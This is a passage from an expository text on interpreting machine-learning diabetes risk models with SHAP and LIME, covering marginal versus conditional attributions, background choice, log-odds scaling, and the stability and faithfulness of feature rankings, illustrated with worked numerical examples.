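Conditional SHAP averages only over patients who resemble this one on the known features. If the patient's BMI is 35, it fills in glucose levels from people with a BMI of about 35, whereas marginal SHAP fills them in from the whole background dataset.

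Take a model whose score is simply standardised glucose, G. It doesn't use BMI at all, but BMI has a correlation of 0.5 with glucose. Both features follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the patient has G = 2 and BMI = 1. People with a BMI of 1 have an average glucose of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the two methods disagree when only BMI is known:

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with nothing known | 0 | 0 |
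| Prediction with BMI known | 0 | 0.5 |
| Prediction with glucose known | 2 | 2 |
| Prediction with both known | 2 | 2 |
| SHAP value of glucose | 2 | 1.75 |
| SHAP value of BMI | 0 | 0.25 |

The conditional value for glucose is 1.75, the average of 2 − 0 = 2 when glucose comes first and 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 when it comes after BMI. The value for BMI is 0.25, the average of 0.5 when BMI comes first and 0 when it comes after glucose.

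Marginal SHAP shows which inputs the model used to reach this score, compared with the background patients. BMI gets no credit because changing the BMI column would never change the output. Conditional SHAP measures how much learning a feature's value changes the score we should expect, so it does credit BMI, because a high BMI leads us to expect a higher glucose and therefore a higher score. Marginal SHAP is also called "interventional", but the intervention is on the model's input, not on the patient.

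*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in NHANES. It used a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people from their age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. BMI had a marginal SHAP value of zero for everyone because the model didn't include it. Conditional SHAP gave BMI some of the credit and the other features relatively less.

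Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and reset each applicant's features to the average one at a time, starting with those that had the highest SHAP values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This makes sense because conditional SHAP can give a high value to a feature that the model ignores, and resetting that feature doesn't change the prediction. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only one of several correlated features. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. By the same reasoning, a doctor who wants to know why a program flagged a patient needs the marginal version. A researcher choosing features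 to study further may prefer the conditional version, though neither version measures causal effects.

Marginal and conditional SHAP can give different results for the two identical glucose columns from the previous section. Suppose the patient's standardised glucose is 2. If the model puts all its weight on the first column, marginal SHAP gives the columns 2 and 0. If it splits the weight evenly, they get 1 and 1, and with weights of 1.5 and −0.5 they get 3 and −1. Conditional SHAP gives 1 and 1 every time. This is consistent with the three models making the same predictions, but it doesn't show which column each model uses.

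Marginal SHAP can create impossible patients, as shuffling does, because it mixes one patient's values with another's. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) also tested a variant that draws each unknown feature separately, which breaks the links among the background values too. The analysts in that study rated this variant the clearest, so an explanation that people find easy to follow may be based on the least realistic patients.

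Conditional SHAP avoids such patients only if the analyst can estimate how the features vary together. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that this distribution is usually unknown, so the analyst has to approximate it for each group of features. The eight Pima features form 256 groups, and the 21 BRFSS features form more than two million. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes another method, which fills in the missing features using assumed causal links between the features.

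Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional average but suggested computing them as if the features were independent, which gives the marginal version. Whitehouse and colleagues write that this version has since become dominant and that the most common software packages use it. A clinician who reads "SHAP" in a paper with no further detail should probably assume the marginal version.

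### Which patients to compare with

Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average. Suppose a model adds 0.05 to the score for each year of age, and the patient is 50. In the Korean hospital data, the average age was 54.9 among people who later developed diabetes and 40.2 in the comparison group. With the comparison group as the background, age has a SHAP value of 0.05 × (50 − 40.2) = +0.49. With the future cases as the background, the value is −0.25. The model and its prediction are the same, but age raises the score in the first calculation and lowers it in the second.

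A feature can have a SHAP value of zero even when the model uses it. For example, a patient of exactly average age gets zero for age, however large the model's coefficient for age.

When features interact, the choice of background patients can move all the credit from one feature to another. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two features. If these are high glucose and high BMI, each 1 if present and 0 if not, the score is 1 only when both are present. Compared with a reference person who has neither, a patient with both gets 0.5 for each feature. Compared with a person who already has high glucose, the same patient gets 0 for glucose and 1 for BMI. Both results are correct for their reference person, so a SHAP chart needs a note identifying the background patients.

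### KernelSHAP, LIME and TreeSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any model because it only needs to run it. Each group of features becomes a row of ones and zeros, 1 for known and 0 for unknown, with the corresponding prediction as the outcome. A weighted linear regression on these rows then has the SHAP values as its coefficients. The weight of a row with z known features out of M is:

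(M − 1) / [ (number of groups of size z) × z × (M − z) ]

With eight features, KernelSHAP gives a group of one or seven features a weight of 0.125 and a group of four a weight of 0.00625. Small and large groups get the most weight because they show most directly what one feature does alone or when added to nearly all the others. With 100 background patients, explaining one prediction from eight features takes up to 256 × 100 = 25,600 runs of the model. For 21 features, KernelSHAP uses a random sample of the groups, so repeating the calculation can give slightly different values.

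KernelSHAP adapts LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME creates artificial neighbours of a patient by varying the feature values, scores them with the model, and gives closer neighbours more weight. It then fits a simple linear model with few features to those scores and reports the coefficients as the explanation. A large positive coefficient for BMI means that the model's score rises with BMI for patients similar to this one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that LIME fits its linear model to the predicted probability, although a straight line can go below 0 or above 1. Fitting to log-odds would avoid this but make the coefficients harder to relate to the final decision. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weights don't produce Shapley values, so its terms need not add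 up to the prediction. LIME also generates the neighbours randomly, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats as one source of uncertainty in the result.

TreeSHAP works only for tree models, but it calculates exact values quickly. Lundberg and colleagues cut the work from an amount that doubles with each added feature to one that grows with the square of the trees' depth. For the BRFSS model of Donmez and colleagues, which has 100 trees of up to 64 leaves and 21 features, that means roughly 230,000 steps per patient instead of 13 billion. This speed is probably a major reason SHAP is so common in papers that use boosted trees.

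The original form of TreeSHAP, called path-dependent, needs no background data. When a tree asks about an unknown feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by how many training patients went each way. Take a tree with 1,000 training patients. The 800 with a glucose below 126 mg/dL score 0.1. Among the other 200, the 120 with a BMI of 30 or more score 0.8 and the remaining 80 score 0.5. For a patient with high glucose and a BMI of 35, the predictions are:

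- nothing known: 0.216
- only glucose known: 0.68
- only BMI known: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24
- both known: 0.8

Glucose gets 0.512 and BMI gets 0.072. The third line uses the share of all patients who have high glucose, 20%, although that share is probably higher among people with a BMI of 35. Path-dependent TreeSHAP therefore only partly accounts for the correlation between features.

TreeSHAP can also compute marginal values from background data, and the two versions give different values when features are correlated. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases default to the marginal version. Two papers that report using TreeSHAP may therefore have calculated different quantities.

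### From log-odds to probability

A boosted-tree model for a yes-or-no outcome usually adds up log-odds. The odds are the probability of diabetes divided by the probability of not having it, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 0 means 50%, positive scores mean more, and the conversion is:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

SHAP values for such a model are normally in log-odds too. Netayawijit, Chansanam and Sorn-In (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Framework for Diabetes Prediction*, published a waterfall chart, which stacks one patient's SHAP values from the baseline up to the final score. The chart has the first two columns of numbers below, and the formula gives the third:

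| Step | SHAP value | Score so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 0 | 50% |
| Glucose | +0.45 | 0.45 | 61% |
| BMI | +0.23 | 0.68 | 66% |
| Blood pressure | +0.20 | 0.88 | 71% |
| Age | +0.18 | 1.06 | 74% |
| Insulin | +0.15 | 1.21 | 77% |

The +0.18 for age is a change in log-odds, not a rise of 18 percentage points. In this order it adds 3.6 points to the risk. It would add 4.5 if age came first, and less than 1 for someone whose score was already −3, a risk of 4.7%. Adding 0.18 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 1.2. An analyst can instead calculate SHAP values for the probability itself, which add up in percentage points. A feature's credit then depends on how close the other features have already brought the risk to 0% or 100%.

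A patient's predicted risk depends on the baseline as well as the SHAP values, so a doctor can't judge it from the lengths of the bars alone. Netayawijit and colleagues balanced their training data with SMOTE, which creates artificial patients with diabetes by interpolating between real ones, until there were as many patients with diabetes as without. That would explain a baseline of 50%, although only 35% of their 1,500 records were positive. If the baseline were −2.2, the log-odds of a 10% risk, the same five SHAP values would lead to a probability of 27% instead of 77%.

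The chart is more useful for illustrating SHAP's arithmetic than as evidence about diabetes. The chosen model, a random forest, normally outputs a probability, so a score of 1.21 only makes sense after some conversion to log-odds. On that scale, the paper's average SHAP value for glucose, 2.34, would by itself raise a risk from 50% to 91%, yet the value for a high-risk patient with elevated glucose is 0.45. The two numbers are hard to reconcile on one scale. Netayawijit and colleagues describe the Kaggle dataset as synthetic or derivative and the study as a proof of concept.

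### Rankings and plots for many patients

To rank features for a whole population, analysts usually average the absolute SHAP values of each feature across all patients. Most SHAP bar charts plot this mean absolute SHAP value, and Donmez and colleagues used it for their BRFSS ranking. Unlike permutation importance, it doesn't use the diagnoses. It measures how far a feature moves the scores, whether or not that makes them more accurate, so a feature that an overfitted model uses to memorise noise can still rank high.

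The average also doesn't show how the effect is spread among patients. Suppose one feature moves every patient's score by 0.2, and another moves the scores of 5% of patients by 4 and the rest not at all. Both have a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.2. The mean squared SHAP value, which Whitehouse and colleagues name as the other common summary, is 0.04 for the first and 0.8 for the second.

A beeswarm plot, also called a summary plot, shows how each feature's SHAP values are spread across patients. Each feature has a row with one dot per patient, placed further right the more the feature raises that patient's score. The colour shows whether the patient's value for that feature is low (blue) or high (red), and dots pile up where many patients have similar SHAP values. Lundberg and colleagues drew one for a boosted-tree model that predicted death over 20 years, trained on 9,932 people from an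 early NHANES survey. Age ranked first, and its colours changed smoothly from blue on the left to red on the right. Systolic blood pressure had a large effect only for a minority with high readings, who formed a long tail to the right. Lundberg and colleagues take such tails to mean that extreme measurements can "significantly raise your risk of death", but the plot only shows what raises the model's score.

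A dependence plot shows one feature, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In the NHANES plot, dots at the same blood pressure were spread vertically because the SHAP value also depended on the person's other features. When Lundberg and colleagues coloured the dots by age, they found that high blood pressure raised the model's score more in younger people.

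### What a negative value for age means

A model gives a 43-year-old patient a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and values for 53-year-olds are around zero. It seems to follow that the patient would have a higher predicted risk if they were older. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, use this example, from a model of heart disease, to show that the inference is invalid. They describe three common misreadings:

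- Similar patients of a similar age have similar SHAP values for age.
- If older patients have higher SHAP values for age, this patient would score higher if they were older.
- If the dots in a dependence plot rise with age, the predicted risk rises with age.

Günther and colleagues take their counter-examples from a public heart disease dataset. In a random forest, among the 50 patients most similar to one patient, some had positive SHAP values for age and others had negative ones, even when they were almost the same age. In a boosted-tree model, the values looked stable and rose with age among another patient's 50 nearest neighbours. But when the researchers changed only that patient's age and reran the model, the prediction fell as age increased.

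This can happen because a change in age also changes the SHAP values of other features. A small invented diabetes model shows how. Half of the people are older, a quarter have a family history of diabetes, and the two are independent. The model gives these scores:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| No family history | 0 | 0.6 |
| Family history | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The average score is 0.4. For people with a family history, marginal SHAP gives:

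| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value of age | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| SHAP value of family history | +0.45 | +0.15 |
| Score | 0.8 | 0.6 |

As age increases, its SHAP value rises from negative to positive, so a dependence plot would slope upwards, but this patient's score falls by 0.2. Age raises the score for the three-quarters of people without a family history, and SHAP averages that effect into this patient's value for age. The drop appears in the row for family history, where few readers would look for it.

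The misreadings are harmless in an additive model, whose score is a sum of one term per feature. Each SHAP value then depends only on its own feature, and the dependence plot shows exactly how the prediction changes with that feature. The Finnish risk score is additive, and so is a boosted-tree model whose trees each split only once. Boosted-tree models usually aren't additive, because their trees are several levels deep.

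Günther and colleagues propose that whoever supplies a SHAP explanation should attach an explanation card. For each feature, the card shows the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients and two dotted lines that mark the largest and smallest changes in prediction when the feature varies. If the lines are close together, a doctor can read the plot in the intuitive way for patients like this one. If they are far apart, as they were for the patient whose prediction fell with age, the plot can't show how the prediction changes. Günther and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether the cards reduce misreadings. A doctor without a card can ask for the patient's score to be recalculated with a different age, which shows how the model responds but not how the patient's real risk would change.

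## Whether explanations stay the same when the analysis is repeated

Every feature ranking comes from one group of patients, one fitted model and one calculation of the importance scores. If another team repeated the analysis and found a different five most important features, a doctor would have little reason to prefer either list. Stability is how much an explanation stays the same when the analysis is repeated, and it depends on which parts of the analysis the other team redoes.

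### Random sampling, retraining and new patients

Explaining the same model again can give a different result, because some explainers use random numbers. KernelSHAP's values change with the background patients, whom analysts often pick at random, and permutation importance depends on how the feature values happen to be shuffled.

Retraining the model can change the explanation even when the records stay the same. Boosting programs often fit each tree to a random 80% of the patients, and neural networks start from random weights. Changing the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, therefore produces a slightly different model.

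Training the model on a new sample of patients also changes it, because another thousand people from the same clinic will show slightly different correlations between BMI, glucose and diabetes.

Exact TreeSHAP removes most of the random sampling for tree models. The path-dependent version uses no random numbers, and the marginal version gives the same values every time if the background patients stay the same. But TreeSHAP only explains the model it is given, so it can't reduce the changes that come from retraining or new patients.

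Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, measured these sources separately on a breast cancer dataset with 569 records and 30 features (435 feature pairs). A pair's flip rate is the share of runs that rank its two features in the less common order, so it can't exceed 50%. They called a pair unstable if its flip rate was above 10%.

| Model | What changed between runs | Unstable pairs out of 435 |
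|---|---|---|
| One neural network | KernelSHAP's 50 background records | 47 |
| One neural network | KernelSHAP's 200 background records | 18 |
| 20 neural networks | Training seed | 380 |
| 50 XGBoost models | Training seed, with the same records | 67 |
| 50 XGBoost models | Training records, with the same seed | 45 |

Retraining the neural network changed its rankings far more than resampling the background did. The figure of 380 may partly reflect a change of patients, because the default set-up split the records into new training and test sets with each seed. The XGBoost rows come from TreeSHAP, so random sampling in the explainer can't account for their 67 and 45 pairs.

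With random sampling of rows and columns switched off, XGBoost gave the same ranking for every seed. That makes the program repeatable, but it isn't evidence that the ranking is right, because a new set of records would still change it. Permutation importance was less stable than TreeSHAP on the same dataset, with 396 unstable pairs compared with 180.

### Five runs of SHAP on the Pima data

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeated SHAP calculations on four datasets, including the Pima data. Removing records with missing values left 392 of the 768 women. The researchers trained a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and two neural networks on 313 of them and explained the predictions for the other 79. They ran KernelSHAP five times per model, each time with a different set of 100 background patients, a size that SHAP's tutorials commonly use. Comparing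 every pair of runs for each of the 79 women gives 790 comparisons per model. In a separate test, they kept the explainer's settings fixed and varied the training seed.

The researchers compared the explanations in three ways. The distance between the two lists of SHAP values measures how much the values changed. Top-3 overlap is the number of features in both top threes divided by the number in either. Rank-biased overlap compares the whole ranking by averaging the shared fraction of the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, with more weight on the early ranks.

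Suppose one run ranks glucose, BMI, age and insulin first to fourth, another ranks glucose, age, insulin and BMI, and the remaining four features don't move. The two top-three lists contain four different features between them and share two, glucose and age, so the top-3 overlap is 0.5. The shared fraction is 1 for the top one, 0.5 for the top two, 0.67 for the top three and 1 from there on. With the study's weights for eight features, these fractions give a rank-biased overlap of 0.91. BMI's drop out of the top three therefore lowers the top-3 overlap much more than the rank-biased overlap.

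The FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables of data, had the least stable top three features on the diabetes data. They changed in 30% of the comparisons, even though the model and the patient were the same. The leading feature differed in only 5.9% of comparisons, but nine of the 79 women (11.4%) had at least one run with a different leading feature. The SHAP values moved so little that almost no comparison exceeded the distance expected from a random reference model, but small shifts can still reorder features whose values are close together.

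The disagreement on the diabetes data rounded to zero when Hwang and colleagues increased the background to all 313 training patients. This makes sense because KernelSHAP can evaluate all 256 subsets of the eight features, so the choice of background patients is the only source of randomness.

Using a method that picks a representative subset of 100 patients helped less, and the leading feature still changed for 12 of the 79 women. Summarising the background by k-means clustering made the runs agree closely, but the explanations could still be far from the full-background calculation they were meant to approximate. On a large credit dataset, their top three features differed from the full-background top three in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model.

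Conditional SHAP was steadier than marginal SHAP but not fully stable. For the transformer, the top three features matched in 85.7% of comparisons with conditional SHAP and 73.8% with marginal SHAP. For the other neural network, the figures were 82.2% and 80.1%.

On the diabetes data, changing the training seed generally caused more disagreement between explanations than changing the background data, though not for every model. On the two datasets with about 45,000 records, changing the background data caused more. Hwang and colleagues used KernelSHAP even for the tree models, whereas most diabetes papers use boosted trees and TreeSHAP, so the effect of the training seed is the more relevant finding for most diabetes papers.

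Hwang and colleagues tested whether explanations are more stable when the model is confident. They compared predicted probabilities of at least 90% or at most 10% with those between 40% and 60%. Across the datasets, the confident predictions usually had more stable explanations, but some of these explanations still changed as much as the random reference rankings. On the large credit dataset, explanations of confident predictions were less stable than those of uncertain ones for several models. The evidence for diabetes is limited because the comparison leaves out the transformer, and the other neural network gave none of the 79 women a probability in the confident range.

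### Agreement at the top and disagreement below

Some diabetes studies check whether their feature rankings are stable. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Distance-Based Ensemble Framework with SHAP Analysis* (Syed, Taha and colleagues, 2026) combined four boosting models and tested them on the Pima data and on 2,000 records from a hospital in Frankfurt. The study used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and trains the model five times, leaving out a different part each time. It compared the order of the top five features between folds with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for reversed ones. The average τ was 0.92 for the Frankfurt data and 0.88 for the Pima data. Glucose and BMI were the top two features in every fold.

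These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that the order of the other three features is stable. Five features make ten pairs, and τ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by ten. If glucose and BMI always come first and second, seven of the ten pairs are always in the same order, so τ would average 0.7 even if the other three features were ordered at random in every fold.

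If every fold had the same top five features, a τ of 0.88 means an average of 0.6 disagreements per comparison, all of them among the three remaining pairs. Each of those pairs was therefore in opposite orders in about one comparison in five. For the lower three features alone, τ is 0.6 on the Pima data and 0.73 on the Frankfurt data. The test was also lenient, because any two training sets in five-fold cross-validation share three-quarters of their patients.

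The third most important feature was the family-history score on the Frankfurt data and insulin on the Pima data, where about half the women have no recorded insulin level. The mean absolute SHAP values on the Pima data were 0.38 for glucose, 0.24 for BMI, 0.15 for insulin and 0.12 for age. The gap between glucose and BMI would have to change by 0.14 to swap their ranks, but a change of 0.03 is enough to swap insulin and age. Doctors already know that glucose and BMI matter in diabetes, so the "new" risk factors in a paper usually come from the lower ranks, where the order is least certain.

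Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026), in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, studied 233 people who had weight-loss surgery, of whom 147 were in remission from diabetes. They recalculated the SHAP values of a neural network on 200 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random with replacement from the patients in the training data. The top five features stayed the same in 70% of the samples. It's unclear whether the researchers also retrained the network on each sample. If they didn't, the 70% reflects only changes in which patients were explained, and retraining would probably lower it.

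Algeffari and colleagues also ranked the features of a random forest. The top five features of the network and the forest included six distinct features, four of which appeared in both lists, an overlap of 0.67. Both models ranked weight regain first. The network ranked weight before surgery second and BMI before surgery third, and the forest reversed them. They call the rankings hypothesis-generating, which is sensible given that two related measures of body size changed places.

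Xie and Tummala (2025), in *Machine Learning for Sensor Analytics*, also concluded that stable feature importance doesn't ensure reliable predictions. They tested boosting algorithms on tasks that included forecasting blood glucose from continuous monitors, and found that gradual drift in a sensor's calibration reduced the models' accuracy the most. A fitted model can keep relying on the same features in the same order while its sensor readings become increasingly wrong.

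### Near-equal models

Retraining a model can change how its features rank in importance, because many different models fit the same data about equally well (the Rashomon effect).

Suppose a linear model predicts next year's HbA1c from this year's fasting glucose and HbA1c. Both features are standardised, and their correlation is 0.95. The best model gives each a weight of 0.5 and has a mean squared error of 0.5. Moving 0.3 of the weight from one feature to the other changes a patient's prediction by 0.3 times the difference between the two features. That difference has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.1, so the error rises by only 0.3² × 0.1 = 0.009:

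| Weight on glucose | Weight on HbA1c | Mean squared error | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.509 | Glucose |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | Tie |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.509 | HbA1c |

If the two features were uncorrelated, the same move would raise the error to 0.68, and nobody would consider the three models equally good.

Correlation also makes a ranking more sensitive to the choice of patients. For two standardised features in a linear regression, Caraker and colleagues give the smallest possible variance of the estimated difference between their weights, for any unbiased method:

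variance = 2σ² / [n × (1 − ρ)]

Here σ² is the part of the outcome's variance that the features can't explain, n is the number of patients and ρ is the correlation. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 makes the variance ten times as large, so a study would need ten times as many patients to determine the order equally well.

In boosted trees, small random differences early in training can determine which of two correlated features appears more important. The first tree splits on whichever feature reduces the error slightly more in its random sample. That feature then supplies most of the information the two share, so later trees split on the other less often.

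Caraker and colleagues derive that, of two correlated features, the one chosen early in training should end up with 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, or 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. In their simulations at that correlation, it had only 1.3 to 2.5 times as many splits, depending on tree depth.

### Why no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

Caraker and colleagues turned this problem into a theorem about three properties of a feature ranking:

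- Faithful: if a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, the training procedure can produce one model in which the first is more important and another in which the second is. Under this assumption, no ranking has all three properties.

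In the proof, model A relies more on glucose and model B relies more on HbA1c. A complete ranking must put one of these features first, say glucose. If the ranking is stable, it also puts glucose first for model B. But a faithful ranking of model B must put HbA1c first, which is a contradiction. Ranking HbA1c first causes the same contradiction for model A. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

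How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how often its assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues prove that it holds if two correlated features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them wouldn't change the expected error, and if training is random and favours neither. Each order then occurs half the time, so the flip rate is 50%. Fasting glucose and HbA1c are related but not interchangeable, and the same is true of BMI and waist circumference. The order of each pair could flip less often, or not at all.

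Correlated features don't always make a ranking unstable. In the breast cancer data, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 had a flip rate of 2%, because one feature was clearly more important than the other. A lending dataset had three correlated pairs and no flips.

It's less clear how different two features must be before their order stops changing. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports a flip rate of 27% in one simulation and zero in another, both at a correlation of 0.95 with coefficients that differ by 1.

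The flip rate depends mainly on the gap between two features' average importance, compared with how much that gap varies from model to model. If the variation follows a bell curve, the flip rate is:

flip rate = Φ(−gap / standard deviation of the gap)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A gap of half a standard deviation gives a flip rate of 31%, one standard deviation gives 16%, and two give about 2%. On 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, the formula matched the observed rates well for gaps of at least half a standard deviation. For smaller gaps, it predicted a rate of 40%, but the observed rate was 18%. The formula explains how glucose can rank first in every fold while the features below it change order.

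Class imbalance and missing values, both common in diabetes data, make this instability worse. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.8, 7 of 20 correlated pairs were unstable when half the records were positive, and all 20 were unstable when there were at least five negative records for each positive one. Only about one adult in ten has diabetes. In another simulation, with a correlation of 0.9, randomly deleting 10% of the values raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20 out of 20. The Pima dataset is missing far more than 10% of its insulin values.

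Explanations for individual people can vary too. In a simulated lending system with correlated income features, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models and compared the top reason for each applicant's rejection across them. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason depended on the model.

A survey of 77 public datasets used 20 XGBoost models per dataset, each trained with a different seed. A dataset counted as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. Of the 77 datasets, 71 had pairs correlated above 0.5, and 52 (68%) were unstable. Among datasets with fewer than 20 features, 35% were unstable, compared with 93% of those with 20 or more. Six of nine health-related datasets were unstable. In a separate test on a diabetes dataset with ten features, 15 of the 45 feature pairs were unstable.

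Caraker and colleagues call the 68% a conservative lower bound, because a test with 20 models often misses a pair whose true flip rate is just above 10%. But the survey can also count stable pairs as unstable. By their calculation, a pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of appearing unstable. A dataset with 30 such pairs would have about a 90% chance of at least one false alarm if the pairs varied independently. False alarms probably explain part of the high rate among datasets with many features. The 68% is therefore stronger evidence that unstable pairs are common than that most of a typical ranking is unreliable.

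### Averages, ties, groups and rank intervals

One remedy is to average over many models. Caraker and colleagues propose training the same kind of model with different seeds, calculating each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in every model and averaging the results. They compared this with other methods on simulated data with two groups of five correlated features:

| Method | Flip rate at correlation 0.5 | Flip rate at correlation 0.9 | Share of pairs put in order |
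|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 16.0% | 18.7% | All |
| One model, SHAP on resampled records | 16.2% | 18.8% | All |
| Average of 25 models | 3.8% | 3.7% | All |
| Confidence intervals, no order where they overlap | 0.2% | 3.1% | About 55% |

Resampling the records for one model didn't reduce the instability, because it came from retraining. Averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate by about three-quarters or more. According to the paper's summary, 25 models bring the rate below 1%, but these results don't support that.

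The number of models needed depends on how close the two features are. For a flip rate of 5%, Caraker and colleagues derive:

number of models = 2.71 × (standard deviation of the gap / gap)²

A gap of half a standard deviation requires averaging 11 models. The two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 had a gap of 0.15 standard deviations, which requires about 120. Their flip rate was still 29.8% with averages of 25 models. It dropped to zero with averages of 50, but probably only because the researchers had trained just 50 models, so every average used the same ones.

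Averaging has two other limits. The average describes what similar models tend to rely on, which may differ from what a clinic's own model relies on. Because all 25 models were trained on the same 392 women, they will all reflect anything unusual about those women.

Reporting ties gives up completeness in exchange for stability. Caraker and colleagues recommend training several models and testing each pair with

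Z = average gap / (standard deviation of the gap / √number of models)

and reporting a tie if Z is below 1.96. The opposite result needs careful reading. With 25 models, a Z of 1.96 corresponds to a gap of only 0.39 standard deviations. By their own formula, about 35% of single models would still put the two features in the opposite order. The test shows that the average order is probably real, but a doctor using one model needs the flip rate as well.

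Reporting the total importance of a group of correlated features avoids having to rank the features within it. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, features in the same group swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons between runs, but features in different groups did so in fewer than 2%. A diabetes paper could report one total for fasting glucose and HbA1c, and another for BMI, weight and waist circumference.

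The analyst should add the signed SHAP values of related columns for each patient before taking absolute values. For example, if two identical glucose columns have SHAP values of 3 and −1, the signed total is 2, which is the model's response to glucose, but the absolute values add up to 4.

Grouping features can also change what ranks first. In the remission study, weight regain ranked first for the neural network, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.047. Weight and BMI before surgery had values of 0.031 and 0.026, so as a group they could reach 0.057 and rank first instead. The analyst should therefore choose the groups on medical grounds before seeing the ranking.

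Rank intervals keep the individual features but show how far each one moves. Hwang and colleagues give an example from their credit data, for an applicant whom the model considered a bad risk with 94% probability. These are the results of five runs with the same model:

| Feature | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Current account | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
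| Amount of credit | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Length of the loan | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing loans | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

The study defines a stable core as the features that reach the top three in at least four of five runs. This applicant had no features in the stable core, while the median applicant had three. A SHAP chart from a single run would have looked equally definite for both.

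Five runs give only a rough interval. If a feature takes an extreme rank in one run out of ten, there is a 59% chance that none of the five runs will show it. These runs also varied only the explainer. To include variation from retraining and the choice of patients, an analyst can draw a bootstrap sample, retrain the model with a new seed, recalculate the explanation and repeat this a few hundred times. For a small boosted-tree model, that takes little computing time.

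A bootstrap interval for a feature's rank only covers variation among patients like those in the study. Gul and colleagues' cases and controls were of similar age, so age would rank low in nearly every bootstrap sample and its interval would be narrow. In a sample of the general population, age could still rank near the top.

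## Whether explanations describe the model correctly

An explanation also needs to be faithful, which means that it correctly describes what the model computes. Giving the same ranking in every run is not enough, because a program that always listed the features alphabetically would do that without revealing anything about the model. Faithfulness is different from plausibility, which is how well an explanation fits what a doctor already believes. If a model flags patients mainly by the clinic that sent their blood sample, but the explanation ranks glucose first, most doctors would accept the explanation even though it is wrong about the model.

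### Testing an explanation against the model

No dataset lists the true importance of each feature, but an analyst can always run the model again. One kind of test changes some of a patient's features and compares the change in the score with the change that the explanation predicts. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure of this kind called infidelity:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

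The earlier model gives a score of 1 only to patients with both high glucose and high BMI. For such a patient, SHAP assigns 0.5 to each feature when the reference person has neither. Another explanation could assign 1 to each, because resetting either feature to normal lowers the score to 0.

| Features reset to normal | Actual drop in score | Drop predicted by SHAP (0.5 and 0.5) | Drop predicted by the rival (1 and 1) |
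|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| BMI | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the analyst resets one feature at a time, SHAP has an infidelity of 0.25 and the rival explanation has 0. If the analyst resets both features together, SHAP has 0 and the rival has 1. No pair of numbers can match all three resets, because both numbers would have to be 1 and so would their sum. An explanation with one number per feature therefore can't be completely faithful to this model, and which explanation looks better depends on the test.

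Resetting features can create unrealistic patients, as shuffling does. Retraining without the top-ranked features tests a new model instead of the one in use. Another check replaces the model's fitted parameters with random numbers. If the explanation barely changes, it can't be describing what the model learned. Passing this check doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, and Sarpong and Commey's table of published results has none for SHAP or LIME. They also cite evidence that the method that scores best on one faithfulness measure often scores worst on another.

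Khokhar, Pentangelo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Accurate Diabetes Prediction Using Machine Learning*, distinguish faithfulness from fidelity, which is how closely an explanation reproduces the model's predictions. When features are correlated, an explanation can have high fidelity and still name the wrong feature. For example, a simple formula based on HbA1c could reproduce most of the scores of a model that uses only fasting glucose.

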